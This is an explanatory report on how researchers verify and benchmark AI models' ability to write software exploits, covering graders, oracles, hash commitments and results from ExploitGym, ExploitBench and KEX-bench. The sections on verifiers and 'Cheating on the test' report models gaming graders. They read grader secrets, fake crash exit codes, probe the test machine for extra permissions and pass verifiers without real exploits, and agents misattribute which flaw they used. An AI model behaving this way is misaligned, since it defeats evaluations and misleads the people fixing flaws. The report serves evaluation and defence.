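Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview exploited FreeBSD "fully autonomously", by which they mean that no human took part in finding or exploiting the flaw after the initial request. This definition is reasonable and demanding, but it doesn't cover what people did before the request or after the run.

Anthropic's staff chose FreeBSD as a target, wrote the scaffold, and prepared a container where the model could run the software and study its source code. The model chose the files, the flaw and the method of attack. An outside attacker would also have to do the staff's part, but for free, open-source software such as FreeBSD, that mostly takes ordinary engineering skill.

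A person or an automatic tool also has to discard the failed runs. Anthropic ran its scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Automatic tools can recognise a memory error, so discarding the failures took little human judgement and nobody had to read every failed transcript. Hacktron's researcher, by contrast, had to decide which sessions were hopeless.

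Mythos Preview and staff together built the web page that can write to the operating system's kernel. The model found the browser flaws and built the first stage of the exploit by itself, and staff then worked with it to make the attack more severe.

The people involved need not be experts. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find remote code execution flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This anecdote doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but if it is typical, people in such cases contribute little more than a request.

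Reports on Anthropic's newer, unreleased model describe a similar division of labour. Kumari writes in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that the model could investigate a target, test approaches and link several flaws into one attack. According to IT-Administrator, it wrote the remote Linux exploit after an initial instruction, and Anthropic says that such models can now combine flaws with little human involvement. Neither article quantifies that involvement in hours.

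### Costs that are paid once

People can build a scaffold once and then use it thousands of times. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, argues that exploit writing can run at scale with only an environment in which an agent can search for a solution without help and a fast, accurate way to check that solution without a human. Once both exist, an attacker's output is limited by how many tokens they can afford rather than how many hackers they employ.

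Heelan tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. He set six tasks with different protections and goals, and the agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. Most tasks took less than an hour, and a full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest task took GPT-5.2 just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the others he ran alongside it. He points out that QuickJS is at least ten times less complex than the engines in Chrome and Firefox, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a major browser.

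The argument works for preparation but not for steering. If a team writes *n* exploits with the same scaffold, then

human time per exploit = (set-up time ÷ *n*) + steering time + checking time

If set-up took 100 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add two hours to each of 50 exploits. But if every exploit also needed 20 hours of steering, as Hacktron's did, the time per exploit would never fall below 20 hours. Some of Hacktron's 20 hours were probably set-up, since the researcher names the scaffolding as one of the hardest parts. Only a better model would reduce the rest, so the "limited nudges" in the later experiment matter more than its lower cost.

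Heelan adds that exploit writing suits agents better than other parts of an attack, because an agent can practise on its own copy of the target, fail as often as necessary, and use the exploit only when it works. Someone who has already broken into a company's network can't practise like that, because one wrong move may alert the defenders and end the attack.

Checking is the human work most likely to grow, because every new result needs it. Opus 4.6 reported its first Firefox flaw after twenty minutes of work, and three Anthropic researchers confirmed it before the team filed a report. By the time they had finished, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser's engine. Automatic verifiers can take over much of this work, but they also need human attention. In the test on CVE-2026-2796, the team had to strengthen its verifier several times because the model kept finding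 ways to pass without a real exploit.

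## How do researchers check that an exploit works as claimed?

Researchers check an exploit by running it on a test machine and looking for an effect that only a working exploit could produce. They call an automatic check like this an oracle. A weak oracle only detects a memory error, while a strong one picks a random value or address when the exploit runs and tests whether the exploit can reach it. Outsiders can't run these checks on an exploit that a company keeps secret, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as confirmation from the software's developers.

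### Detecting a memory error

AddressSanitizer is a tool that adds checks to a program during compilation. If the program uses memory outside a block, or in a block it has already released, the tool stops the program and reports the error. Carlini and colleagues use it to check whether the flaws a model reports are real, and they say it gave them no false positives on FFmpeg. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all 112 proved real.

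An AddressSanitizer report shows that a program made a memory error, but not what an attacker could do with it. The tool stops the program at the first forbidden memory access, so an exploit never reaches its later stages. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild their targets without such tools before any model could exploit them.

A detector that stops early can also hide how serious a flaw is. In November 2024, a fuzzer reported that part of Linux's networking code read memory outside its block. The code then wrote to the same wrong position, but the kernel's detector flagged only the read, even though the write is far more useful to an attacker. Mythos Preview later turned this flaw into a privilege escalation.

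Some flaws don't trigger the tool. V8 has a compiler that translates JavaScript into machine code while a page runs. Lee and Brumley found that flaws in this compiler rarely cause a crash, because they usually produce incorrect machine code rather than an immediate memory error. Most logic flaws don't trigger the tool either.

### Capturing a secret

Researchers can prove much more by hiding a secret that only a successful attacker could read. In ExploitGym, the test built by Wang and colleagues, each target machine generates a new secret, called a flag, and stores it where the model's program has no permission to read it. The model develops its exploit on one machine and then attacks a separate target. It can't have memorised the new flag, so if it submits the correct one, its exploit must have crossed the permission boundary.

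This only works if the model has no easier way to get the flag. For ordinary programs and for V8, a small helper program with root's permissions reads the flag, and the model has to take over the target program to start the helper. V8's test version normally lets any script read files and run commands, so Wang and colleagues removed those functions. They also left out some programs that run scripts and have such functions built in, because a model could have used a single line of script to run commands.

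A captured flag shows that an exploit crossed the boundary, but not which flaw it used. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in ExploitGym, but only 120 of those exploits used the flaw it had been given. Models that used a different flaw had usually found a more powerful one nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, a model decided that its assigned flaw was unusable and searched the program for another, occasionally by fuzzing. Either result would serve an attacker, but a developer can't tell from the flag alone how dangerous a particular flaw is.

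### Setting a random challenge

A flag also gives no credit for partial progress. ExploitBench does, and it checks most of its 16 capabilities by challenge and response. To test whether an exploit can read memory at any address, for example, the grader stores a random number at an address outside V8's internal sandbox, gives the exploit that address, and checks that the exploit returns the same number.

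| Stage | Capabilities | How the grader checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw (2) | Run the function that the patch changed; run the changed lines | A special build of V8 records which lines ran |
| Triggering the flaw (3) | End differently on the vulnerable and fixed versions; cause an AddressSanitizer report; crash only the vulnerable version | The grader runs the same input on both versions |
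| Primitives inside the sandbox (4) | Find an object's address; make V8 accept a chosen address as an object; read memory; write memory | The grader uses random objects, positions and values |
| Primitives outside the sandbox (5) | Locate the program, its standard library and its stack; read any memory; write any memory | The grader compares the addresses with the real ones and sets random values to read or write |
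| Control (2) | Redirect execution; run the attacker's own code | The grader picks a random address to jump to, and a random label that the exploit must attach to the program's main thread |

Luck can't explain a pass. The number in the test for reading memory inside the sandbox has 32 bits, so a blind guess is right once in 2^32 tries, or about once in four billion. The exploit has to pass three rounds with different values, which reduces the chance to

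(1/2^32)^3 = 1/2^96

The grader also receives the results through a separate channel, so an exploit can't pass just by printing the expected answer.

The label in the last row works as a check because JavaScript has no function for setting it, so an exploit that sets it must be running its own instructions and making requests directly to the operating system. Lee and Brumley chose this check over a helper program like ExploitGym's because an exploit can reach a helper by any route, including debugging features that a real browser wouldn't offer. Their stricter check works only for V8, and it rejects some genuine exploits, such as those that finish in a different thread.

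*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares even the top grade to taking over one browser tab, which does not give control of the computer.

Random challenges can also verify kernel exploits. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, built 45 tasks from 40 known flaws in Linux and Windows. In some Linux tasks, a test module puts random values in the kernel's memory each time the machine starts, and the exploit has to read or overwrite one of them. In the Windows tasks, the verifier picks an address and a value, and a debugger on a second virtual machine checks that address for exactly that value. Many apparent successes fail these checks. Without an example input, Opus 4.6 triggered a kernel memory error in 21 of the 25 Linux tasks but produced the required primitive in only 14.

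Verifiers can have bugs too, so Jang and colleagues tested their four Linux verifiers on 108 cases, including correct exploits, failed ones and attempts to fool the verifier. They got the expected result in all 324 runs. They tested the Windows verifier less thoroughly, so its results are a little less trustworthy. The models' test stops at primitives, so a pass doesn't show that the model could have gone on to gain root access.

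### Was it the right flaw?

Researchers can check which flaw an exploit used by running it on a version of the program in which developers have fixed only the flaw it is supposed to use. If the exploit still works, it must have used a different flaw. If it fails, it probably used the one that was fixed. But a patch can also move code in memory, which may be enough to break an exploit that depends on exact addresses. The test is therefore more convincing for a simple crash than for a finished exploit.

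ExploitBench uses this comparison to grade crashes. Its grader checks primitives and code execution on the vulnerable version, so a model that achieved either through a different flaw in V8 might still receive credit.

ExploitGym uses two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to judge whether an exploit used the assigned flaw. Each model reads the full record of every attempt that captured the flag. To test the judges, two of the researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58. Claude agreed on 56, and in the other two it accepted an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw. The two judges agreed with each other on 94% of 313 attempts, and humans decided the cases where they disagreed.

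Claude alone judged the runs that Anthropic carried out, including Mythos Preview's. The hand-labelled sample contained 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw, and Claude wrongly accepted two of them, or about 7%. At that rate, roughly five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes. That is too few to change its lead over GPT-5.5, although an error rate based on 28 cases is very rough.

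OpenAI encountered the same problem outside a benchmark. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* describes an automated system in which AI agents look for flaws in the Linux kernel and write exploits for them. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different zero-day from the one assigned.

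All 20 exploits got root, so they would all have passed a check that only looked for a captured flag. But crediting the assigned flaw could mislead the people fixing the kernel. They might think that flaw is more dangerous than it is and fix it first, which wouldn't stop the exploit. The flaw that gave root could go unreported. A count of exploitable flaws could also be wrong, because several exploits might depend on the same one.

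OpenAI responded by tightening the agents' task rules and adding an independent check that each exploit uses its assigned flaw. OpenAI's security researchers also review every exploit before the company reports anything to the kernel's maintainers. Help Net Security doesn't explain how the independent check works, so it's hard to judge how many exploits that use the wrong flaw would still get through.

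### Does it work more than once?

Reliability can mean how often a finished exploit works or how often a model manages to write one, and researchers need different tests for each.

To test an exploit, researchers run the same file repeatedly on fresh machines. A machine that has already been attacked may still have memory arranged in a way that helps the exploit, and its addresses may be unchanged. Jang and colleagues therefore start each Linux attempt on a clean virtual machine. ExploitBench rearranges memory between its three rounds and gives credit only if the exploit passes all three.

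This rule is meant to exclude unreliable exploits. If an exploit works with probability *p* in each round, and the rounds are independent, it passes with probability *p*³. An exploit that works 90% of the time passes 73% of the time, and one that works half the time passes only 12.5% of the time. However, a model may submit its exploit as often as it likes and keeps any credit it earns. If it submits the half-reliable exploit ten times, the chance of at least one pass is

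1 − (1 − 0.125)^10 ≈ 74%

A pass shows that the exploit worked three times in a row, but not that it works nearly every time. Lee and Brumley also point out that they don't test the conditions of a real attack, where the attacker may not know the exact version of the target or the state of its memory.

Researchers test a model by having it repeat the whole task from the start. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on all their tasks, giving it an example input that triggered each flaw. It solved 8 to 13 of the 25 Linux tasks per run, averaging about 10, but across the five runs it solved 21 at least once.

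A single run can therefore score much lower than the best of several. ExploitBench reports the best of three runs. When Mythos Preview achieved code execution on a flaw, it typically did so in two of the three. Best-of-several scores are reasonable for estimating risk, because an attacker can discard the failures and use the exploit that works, but they would be misleading as a forecast of a single attempt.

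### Checking exploits that nobody can inspect

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The company withheld the details to avoid helping attackers, so readers had to judge most of its claims without seeing the exploits.

As one check, Anthropic hired security contractors to review the model's bug reports by hand before the reports were sent to developers. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. If the pattern holds for the remaining findings, Carlini and colleagues say, those include over a thousand more critical flaws.

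The sample is large enough to keep random error on the 89% to about four percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that Anthropic sends the contractors the flaws it considers most severe, and their agreement on those may not carry over to thousands of others. A severity rating also doesn't show that anyone has written a working exploit.

Developers provide more independent evidence that a flaw is real when they confirm it, assign it a CVE number or release a patch. They know the code well and have little reason to invent problems in their own software. By the end of OpenAI's ten-day Linux scan and review, 61 of the privilege escalation flaws had patches in the main kernel, and another 43 had patches waiting to go in.

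Developers can fix a memory error without finding out whether it lets an attacker gain root access, and a CVE entry doesn't confirm that an exploit works. If a notice credits a model or its maker, the credit shows where the report came from, but not how much help the model had.

Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps by replicating results. Calif's exploit for the FreeBSD flaw shows, independently of Anthropic, that the flaw can be used to gain root access. But Calif guided an older model, so that work can't confirm that Mythos Preview needed no guidance.

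Others can repeat Lee and Brumley's benchmark tests of publicly available models, because Lee and Brumley have published their code, their test machines and the transcripts from those models. Mythos Preview was not publicly available. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This is stronger evidence than an unchecked company claim, but weaker than a test that outsiders run themselves.

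### What a published hash proves

Anthropic also published cryptographic commitments, which let it prove later that it already had certain files in April. It passed each file through SHA3-224, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a 224-bit number, written as 56 letters and digits. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different number.

Publishing the hash doesn't reveal the flaw, because nobody knows a practical way to work out an unknown report from its hash. Anthropic also can't publish a hash now and swap in a better file later, because creating two files with the same hash would take about 2^112 attempts by the best general method, which is impractical.

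Carlini and colleagues listed 15 hashes, seven for written reports and eight for proofs of concept. The files cover browsers, a virtual machine monitor, privilege escalations and cryptography libraries, among other subjects. Once Anthropic publishes a file, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the one from April.

A match proves that Anthropic had exactly that file when it published the hash, but not that the exploit in it works. Before the file is public, the hash doesn't even prove that there is an exploit, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. Once the file is public, other researchers can test the exploit on the old version of the software, but the hash still doesn't show whether a model wrote it or how much a human contributed.

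A company could also mislead readers by making many commitments and opening only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic reduced this risk by promising to open all 15, so readers can see which ones it hasn't opened.

Anthropic promised to open each commitment within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the developers. Until it does, the commitment gives outsiders no evidence about how good the exploit is. For a flaw reported on 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. On 17 July, Anthropic's post still showed all 15 hashes instead of the promised links. One hash was for a report on a cryptography flaw that had become public 101 days earlier, on the morning of the announcement. It is unclear whether Anthropic has opened any of the commitments since July.

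### Memorised solutions

A model may pass a test because its training data included the answer, such as the published walkthroughs that Mythos Preview referred to. The exploit may work, but it is weak evidence that the model could attack a flaw nobody has written about.

Random challenges prevent a model from simply reusing an old solution. Jang and colleagues retried six old solutions containing values from an earlier run after a restart, and the verifiers rejected all six. But the researchers say they can't rule out that a model remembers the method and applies it to the new values. Lee and Brumley saw models use familiar techniques without reproducing known exploits word for word. They compare this to how human researchers work, which is fair, since few people invent a new technique for every exploit.

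Researchers also have to stop models from looking up the answer during the test. ExploitGym limits internet access to downloading standard software packages and build tools, and Jang and colleagues turn off web search.

A better remedy is to use flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Cheng and colleagues did this for smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold money. They used 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest cutoff date of any model they tested. Enough recent cases are hard to find. Jang and colleagues had only three, too few for a meaningful success rate. Such a test also goes out of date once newer models train on later data.

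A zero-day rules out a memorised answer only if the flaw is new, and whether the FreeBSD flaw was new is disputed. For known flaws, there is occasionally direct evidence that a model did not copy its solution. For CVE-2023-6702 in V8, Mythos Preview followed a plan that ExploitBench's Seunghyun Lee had discussed privately with the developer of an earlier exploit. They had dismissed it as too complex. Lee says that no information about this technique was public, so the model must have worked out at least that part itself.

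### Weakened test settings

An exploit that works in a test may fail on a real system if the researchers switched off some of the protections. ExploitGym's main scores come from tests with some protections off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the standard protections on, Mythos Preview's successes dropped from 157 to 45. Reporting both numbers is the right approach, because the first measures whether a model can exploit a flaw at all and the second measures its success in conditions closer to those an attacker would face.

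ExploitBench leaves V8's sandbox on throughout, and OpenAI's agents attacked a standard desktop Linux system with its normal protections. Carlini and colleagues say their zero-day exploits worked with "all defenses enabled", but this can only mean the defences each system has. FreeBSD's kernel, for example, doesn't randomise its position in memory. A claim about a "fully hardened" target is hard to interpret without a list of its protections.

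Test settings can also make a model look weaker than it is. Wang and colleagues did not have a known exploit for every flaw, so some of their tasks may be impossible. Some models refused to write exploits for safety reasons, and others may have needed more than the two hours allowed. A failure is therefore weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success.

### Cheating on the test

Models sometimes attack the grader instead of the target. In early versions of ExploitBench, a model could pass by reading the grader's secrets from disk, or by ending its program with the exit code that normally signals a crash. Lee and Brumley removed the functions that made these tricks possible. They also keep the grader's files where the model can't change them.

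After the tests, the researchers searched the records of 615 runs for suspicious behaviour and found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address. These may have reflected laziness as often as cheating, and all of them failed because the addresses changed between rounds. In 19 other cases, a model tried to inspect the grader or gain extra permissions on the test machine, and in two it tried to write files outside its own folder. The test machine blocked these attempts, and none earned any credit.

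The audit may not have covered Mythos Preview, the model that matters most. It counted 615 runs, but nine models making three runs on each of 41 flaws would produce 1,107. Five models would produce exactly 615, and five of the nine came from companies other than Anthropic. If those were the five, the audit left out Mythos Preview, and the evidence that it didn't cheat comes from the design of the grader and from Lee and Brumley's separate review of its transcripts.

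## How often do models succeed in controlled tests?

Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most published tests, built working exploits for 5% of the flaws in ExploitGym with standard protections on, and for 44% of those in ExploitBench. No other model reached 5% under either set of conditions. The two tests differ in what the model is given, how much time it has and how many attempts count, so a success rate means little without those details.

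### GPT-4's 87% in 2024

High success rates predate Mythos Preview. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the public descriptions of 15 known flaws and reported that it exploited 87% of them, while nine other models exploited none.

Given descriptions of 15 flaws, GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) at least once in five attempts. On a single attempt, it succeeded 40% of the time. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one of the 15, even with five attempts.

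The tasks were also much easier than those in the 2026 tests. Most of the flaws were in web applications, where an attacker can often succeed by typing a malicious command into a form, and none required the model to corrupt memory. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those, so memorised solutions can't explain its score. But it could search the web during the test, which might explain part of the score. The study is good evidence that a 2024 model could carry out familiar web attacks from a description, but it provides almost no evidence about attacks on kernels or browsers.

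### Anthropic's Firefox test and crash ladder

Anthropic's Firefox test gave models flaws and inputs that caused crashes. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in 2 of about 350 attempts (0.6%). When Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of a register, a small slot that holds values the processor is working on, which is often close to controlling what the processor does next.

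The 181 successes are successful attempts, not different flaws. If Mythos Preview also had about 350 attempts, it succeeded roughly half the time. Anthropic published the two results a month apart, in March and April 2026, so the difference between them is the clearest sign of how abruptly exploit writing improved from one model to the next.

Both models attacked a stripped-down target that lacked some of Firefox's defences. Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that those defences would have stopped Opus 4.6's exploits. An attacker using Mythos Preview's exploits would need at least one more flaw to take over a computer through a real copy of Firefox.

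Anthropic's crash ladder is a harder test because the model also has to find the flaw. It covers about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes widely used software. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a project takes in outside data. Anthropic grades the worst crash on its five-tier scale, where tier 5 means complete control over what the program executes next.

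Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten targets.

Ten in 7,000 is only 0.14%, but many entry points may have no exploitable flaw. The ten successes also matter more than the rate to an attacker who needs only one way in. All ten targets were fully patched, so the model must have used unfixed flaws in software that fuzzers had already tested heavily.

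Anthropic also tests its models on smart contracts. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 tasks when given eight attempts at each. It stole $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next-best model. This is good evidence of original problem-solving, because the attacks were too recent for a model to have memorised them. It is weaker evidence about whether models can gain root access, since attacks on smart contracts usually exploit flaws in a program's rules rather than in how it handles memory.

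### ExploitGym: ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel

In ExploitGym, published in May 2026, the model receives a program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours and one attempt to turn the flaw into an exploit, and only exploits that use the assigned flaw count. Wang and colleagues first ran all 898 tasks with some protections off, then switched those protections on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. Each cell below gives the number of flaws exploited with those protections off, then on.

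| Model | Ordinary programs (520 flaws) | V8 (185 flaws) | Linux kernel (193 flaws) | Total (898 flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 | 12 → 0 |
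| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 4 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 → 0 |

With protections off, Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 13%. The strongest models succeeded about as often in V8 as in ordinary programs. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the flaws in each group, and GPT-5.5 exploited 15% in V8 and 14% in ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, probably because of the raw number of successful exploits, but the benchmark has almost three times as many flaws in ordinary programs.

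The kernel was harder to exploit for nearly every model. Everything running on the machine shares the kernel's memory, so other activity disturbs any memory layout the attacker sets up. Many kernel flaws are race conditions, small configuration changes can break an exploit, and a crash leaves little information. Mythos Preview's success rate dropped to 6%, while GPT-5.5 still reached 11% and exploited almost twice as many kernel flaws. An overall ranking can therefore mislead someone who mainly cares about privilege escalation on Linux.

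The models also solved different sets of tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 91 successes in common, and all seven models together exploited 190 flaws. Adding longer runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, with six hours per task, raised the total to 239, or 27% of the benchmark. Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour. An attacker with several models and plenty of time could therefore exploit more flaws than the table shows for any single model.

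GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, including failures. It succeeded on 120 of 898 tasks, so each working exploit cost roughly $260. The same calculation gives about $420 for GPT-5.4 and $1,300 for Opus 4.6, both of which performed worse.

### What the protections stopped

The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits, 83% of GPT-5.5's, 94% of GPT-5.4's and all of those from the other four models. Defences designed against human attackers still work against models, but they work best against the weaker ones. Mythos Preview produced about 1.3 times as many exploits as GPT-5.5 without the protections, and more than twice as many with them.

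Wang and colleagues switched on address randomisation for both ordinary programs and V8. They also switched on stack canaries for the ordinary programs and the engine's internal sandbox for V8. The exploits that still worked mostly used techniques that human attackers already know. Some overwrote only part of an address, which left the rest of its random value correct. Others located the kernel through side channels, which are indirect signs such as how long an operation takes.

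In the kernel tasks, the protections were KASLR and a ban on user namespaces for ordinary accounts. Some kernel exploits may have been lost because the ban put the faulty code out of reach, rather than because the model couldn't get past a defence, but the results don't distinguish between these causes.

In one test with protections turned off, GPT-5.4 was given an input that crashed only a developer version of V8 with extra checks. In the normal version, the input produced a harmless error. GPT-5.4 worked out why, changed the input so that the normal version read the wrong memory, and eventually ran a program of its choice. It could no longer do this with the protections back on, so the test showed real skill at exploiting a flaw but not yet the ability to attack a properly defended V8.

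The counts with protections on are probably a little low, because the researchers reran only the tasks that a model had already solved. The model got no second try at a flaw it had missed the first time through bad luck.

### ExploitBench: where public models stop

ExploitBench, also from May 2026, keeps V8's sandbox on and grades how far each model gets. Each model receives a flaw and its patch, and Lee and Brumley count the best of three runs for each of the 41 flaws. The table gives the number of flaws on which a model reached each stage without coaching.

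| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the sandbox | Primitive outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
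| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, while the other eight models were publicly available. Four of the public models rarely got beyond triggering the flaw. The other four often gained primitives inside the sandbox but almost never escaped it. Lee and Brumley don't think a larger budget would have helped much, because the runs that stalled had very different numbers of turns left.

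The sandbox was still the biggest obstacle for Mythos Preview, though it stopped far fewer attempts than it did for the public models. Mythos Preview gained a primitive inside the sandbox on 35 flaws, escaped on 21 of them (60%), and then ran its own code on 18 of those 21. Lee and Brumley write that it met no boundary on the ladder, but they base this on the 21 flaws where it had already escaped.

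The type of flaw mainly affected the weaker models' results. They did best on type confusion in WebAssembly, where the relevant code is compact and turning a flaw into a primitive takes few steps. They gained no primitives from flaws in V8's compiler, which require understanding how several stages of compilation interact. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds. In The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, Lee says the model also reproduced a flaw that human researchers had failed to reproduce for more than a year.

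GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw when it used Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, in a run that cost $17.80. Without Codex, it had reached every stage but the last on the same flaw. Cheng and colleagues, citing the benchmark's online leaderboard, put the number of flaws at two. Either number is far below Mythos Preview's.

Press reports often give Mythos Preview's result in the coached runs as 21 of 41 flaws, but Lee and Brumley report only 16 for those runs. Cheng and colleagues get 21 by combining coached and uncoached runs, for a total of six attempts per flaw. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), Brumley says that the model can exploit a known Chrome flaw "about 50% of the time". That fits the combined figure, but the chance that a single uncoached run succeeds on a random flaw from the set is closer to 30%, because the model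 exploited 18 flaws without coaching and typically succeeded on those in two runs out of three.

Mythos Preview's uncoached runs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 per exploited flaw. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a flaw. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI could close the gap with Mythos Preview by spending more on computing. However, GPT-5.5's stalled runs left turns unused, which is evidence against this, at least for the model in the form Lee and Brumley tested.

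Brumley warns against extending the V8 results to other software, such as web applications. A model's success rate elsewhere could be higher, because V8 is unusually well defended, or lower, because V8's flaws are unusually well documented.

### KEX-bench: from a crash to a precise primitive

A crash shows only that a model can reach a flaw in the kernel. To gain an exploit primitive, the model must control which memory the faulty code accesses, and often what the code writes there, without crashing the system first.

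KEX-bench, the September 2026 test by Jang and colleagues, measures this gap with 25 tasks on Linux and 20 on Windows. In each Linux task, the model must achieve one of four primitives: leak the kernel's position in memory, redirect its execution, read a chosen block of memory or overwrite one. In each Windows task, it must write a given value to a given address. Models start with a description of the flaw and its patch, and can make up to 200 tool calls on Linux or 300 on Windows. In a second round, they also get an example input that triggers the flaw.

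| Model and scaffold | Crashed the Linux kernel | Gained the Linux primitive | Share of crashes converted | Gained the primitive with an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 21 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 67% | 23 of 25 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 15 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 47% | 19 of 25 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 17 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 29% | 12 of 25 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 17 of 25 | 3 of 25 | 18% | 6 of 25 |
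| Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 3 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0 of 25 |

"Crashed" here includes memory errors that the kernel's own detector reported. Both OpenAI models in the table crashed more kernels than Sonnet 4.6 but gained fewer primitives, so a test that counted crashes would have wrongly ranked them above it.

In one successful test, a model exploited a 2022 Linux flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. The model first got a second, useful block placed directly after the faulty one, then used the overflow to change the second block's recorded length. When the model requested a read of that block, the kernel returned extra data, including an address that revealed the kernel's location in memory. This took more steps than causing a crash, which would have needed only the overflow.

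On another flaw, a use-after-free from 2023, models could trigger the error but couldn't keep two objects overlapping in memory long enough to leak a useful address. None of the 11 combinations of model and scaffold solved that task, even with an example. Across all combinations and both systems, an example raised the success rate from 7.5% to 22.8%. Reaching the flaw was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but more than three-quarters of attempts still failed when an example removed that difficulty.

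The Windows scores were much lower. Opus 4.6 solved one task in 20 without an example and eight in 20 with an example. As Jang and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that Windows is harder to exploit. The models had no source code for it, they used different tools, and they could attempt only one primitive, which none of the Linux tasks required.

Opus 4.6 was the strongest model tested in KEX-bench, but it was far behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym. The gap between crashes and primitives may therefore already be narrower for newer models. KEX-bench also stops at the primitive, so its 14 successes out of 25 are not comparable with counts of finished exploits. In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 completed one kernel exploit out of 193.

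### Why scores differ between tests

ExploitGym and ExploitBench both include V8, so readers can compare how the same models did on it with the sandbox on.

| | ExploitGym's V8 tasks | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 185, from fuzzers and human reports | 41, from a public tracker of V8 exploits |
| What the model receives | A description and a triggering input | A description and the patch |
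| Attempts | One | Three, of which the best counts |
| Limit | Two hours | 300 turns |
| Mythos Preview | 17 (9%) | 18 (44%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 (2%) | 0, or 1 with Codex |

Mythos Preview's rate is almost five times as high in ExploitBench. The choice of flaws probably explains much of the difference. Fuzzers report many errors that nobody can exploit, while a list of flaws with a history of exploits contains fewer of these. Wang and colleagues also found that models did better on the V8 flaws that humans had reported.

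Success also depends on how much time a test allows. In the ExploitBench runs where Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox, it took an average of two hours and five minutes to get its first primitive outside the sandbox. ExploitGym's time limit would have ended many of those runs before that point.

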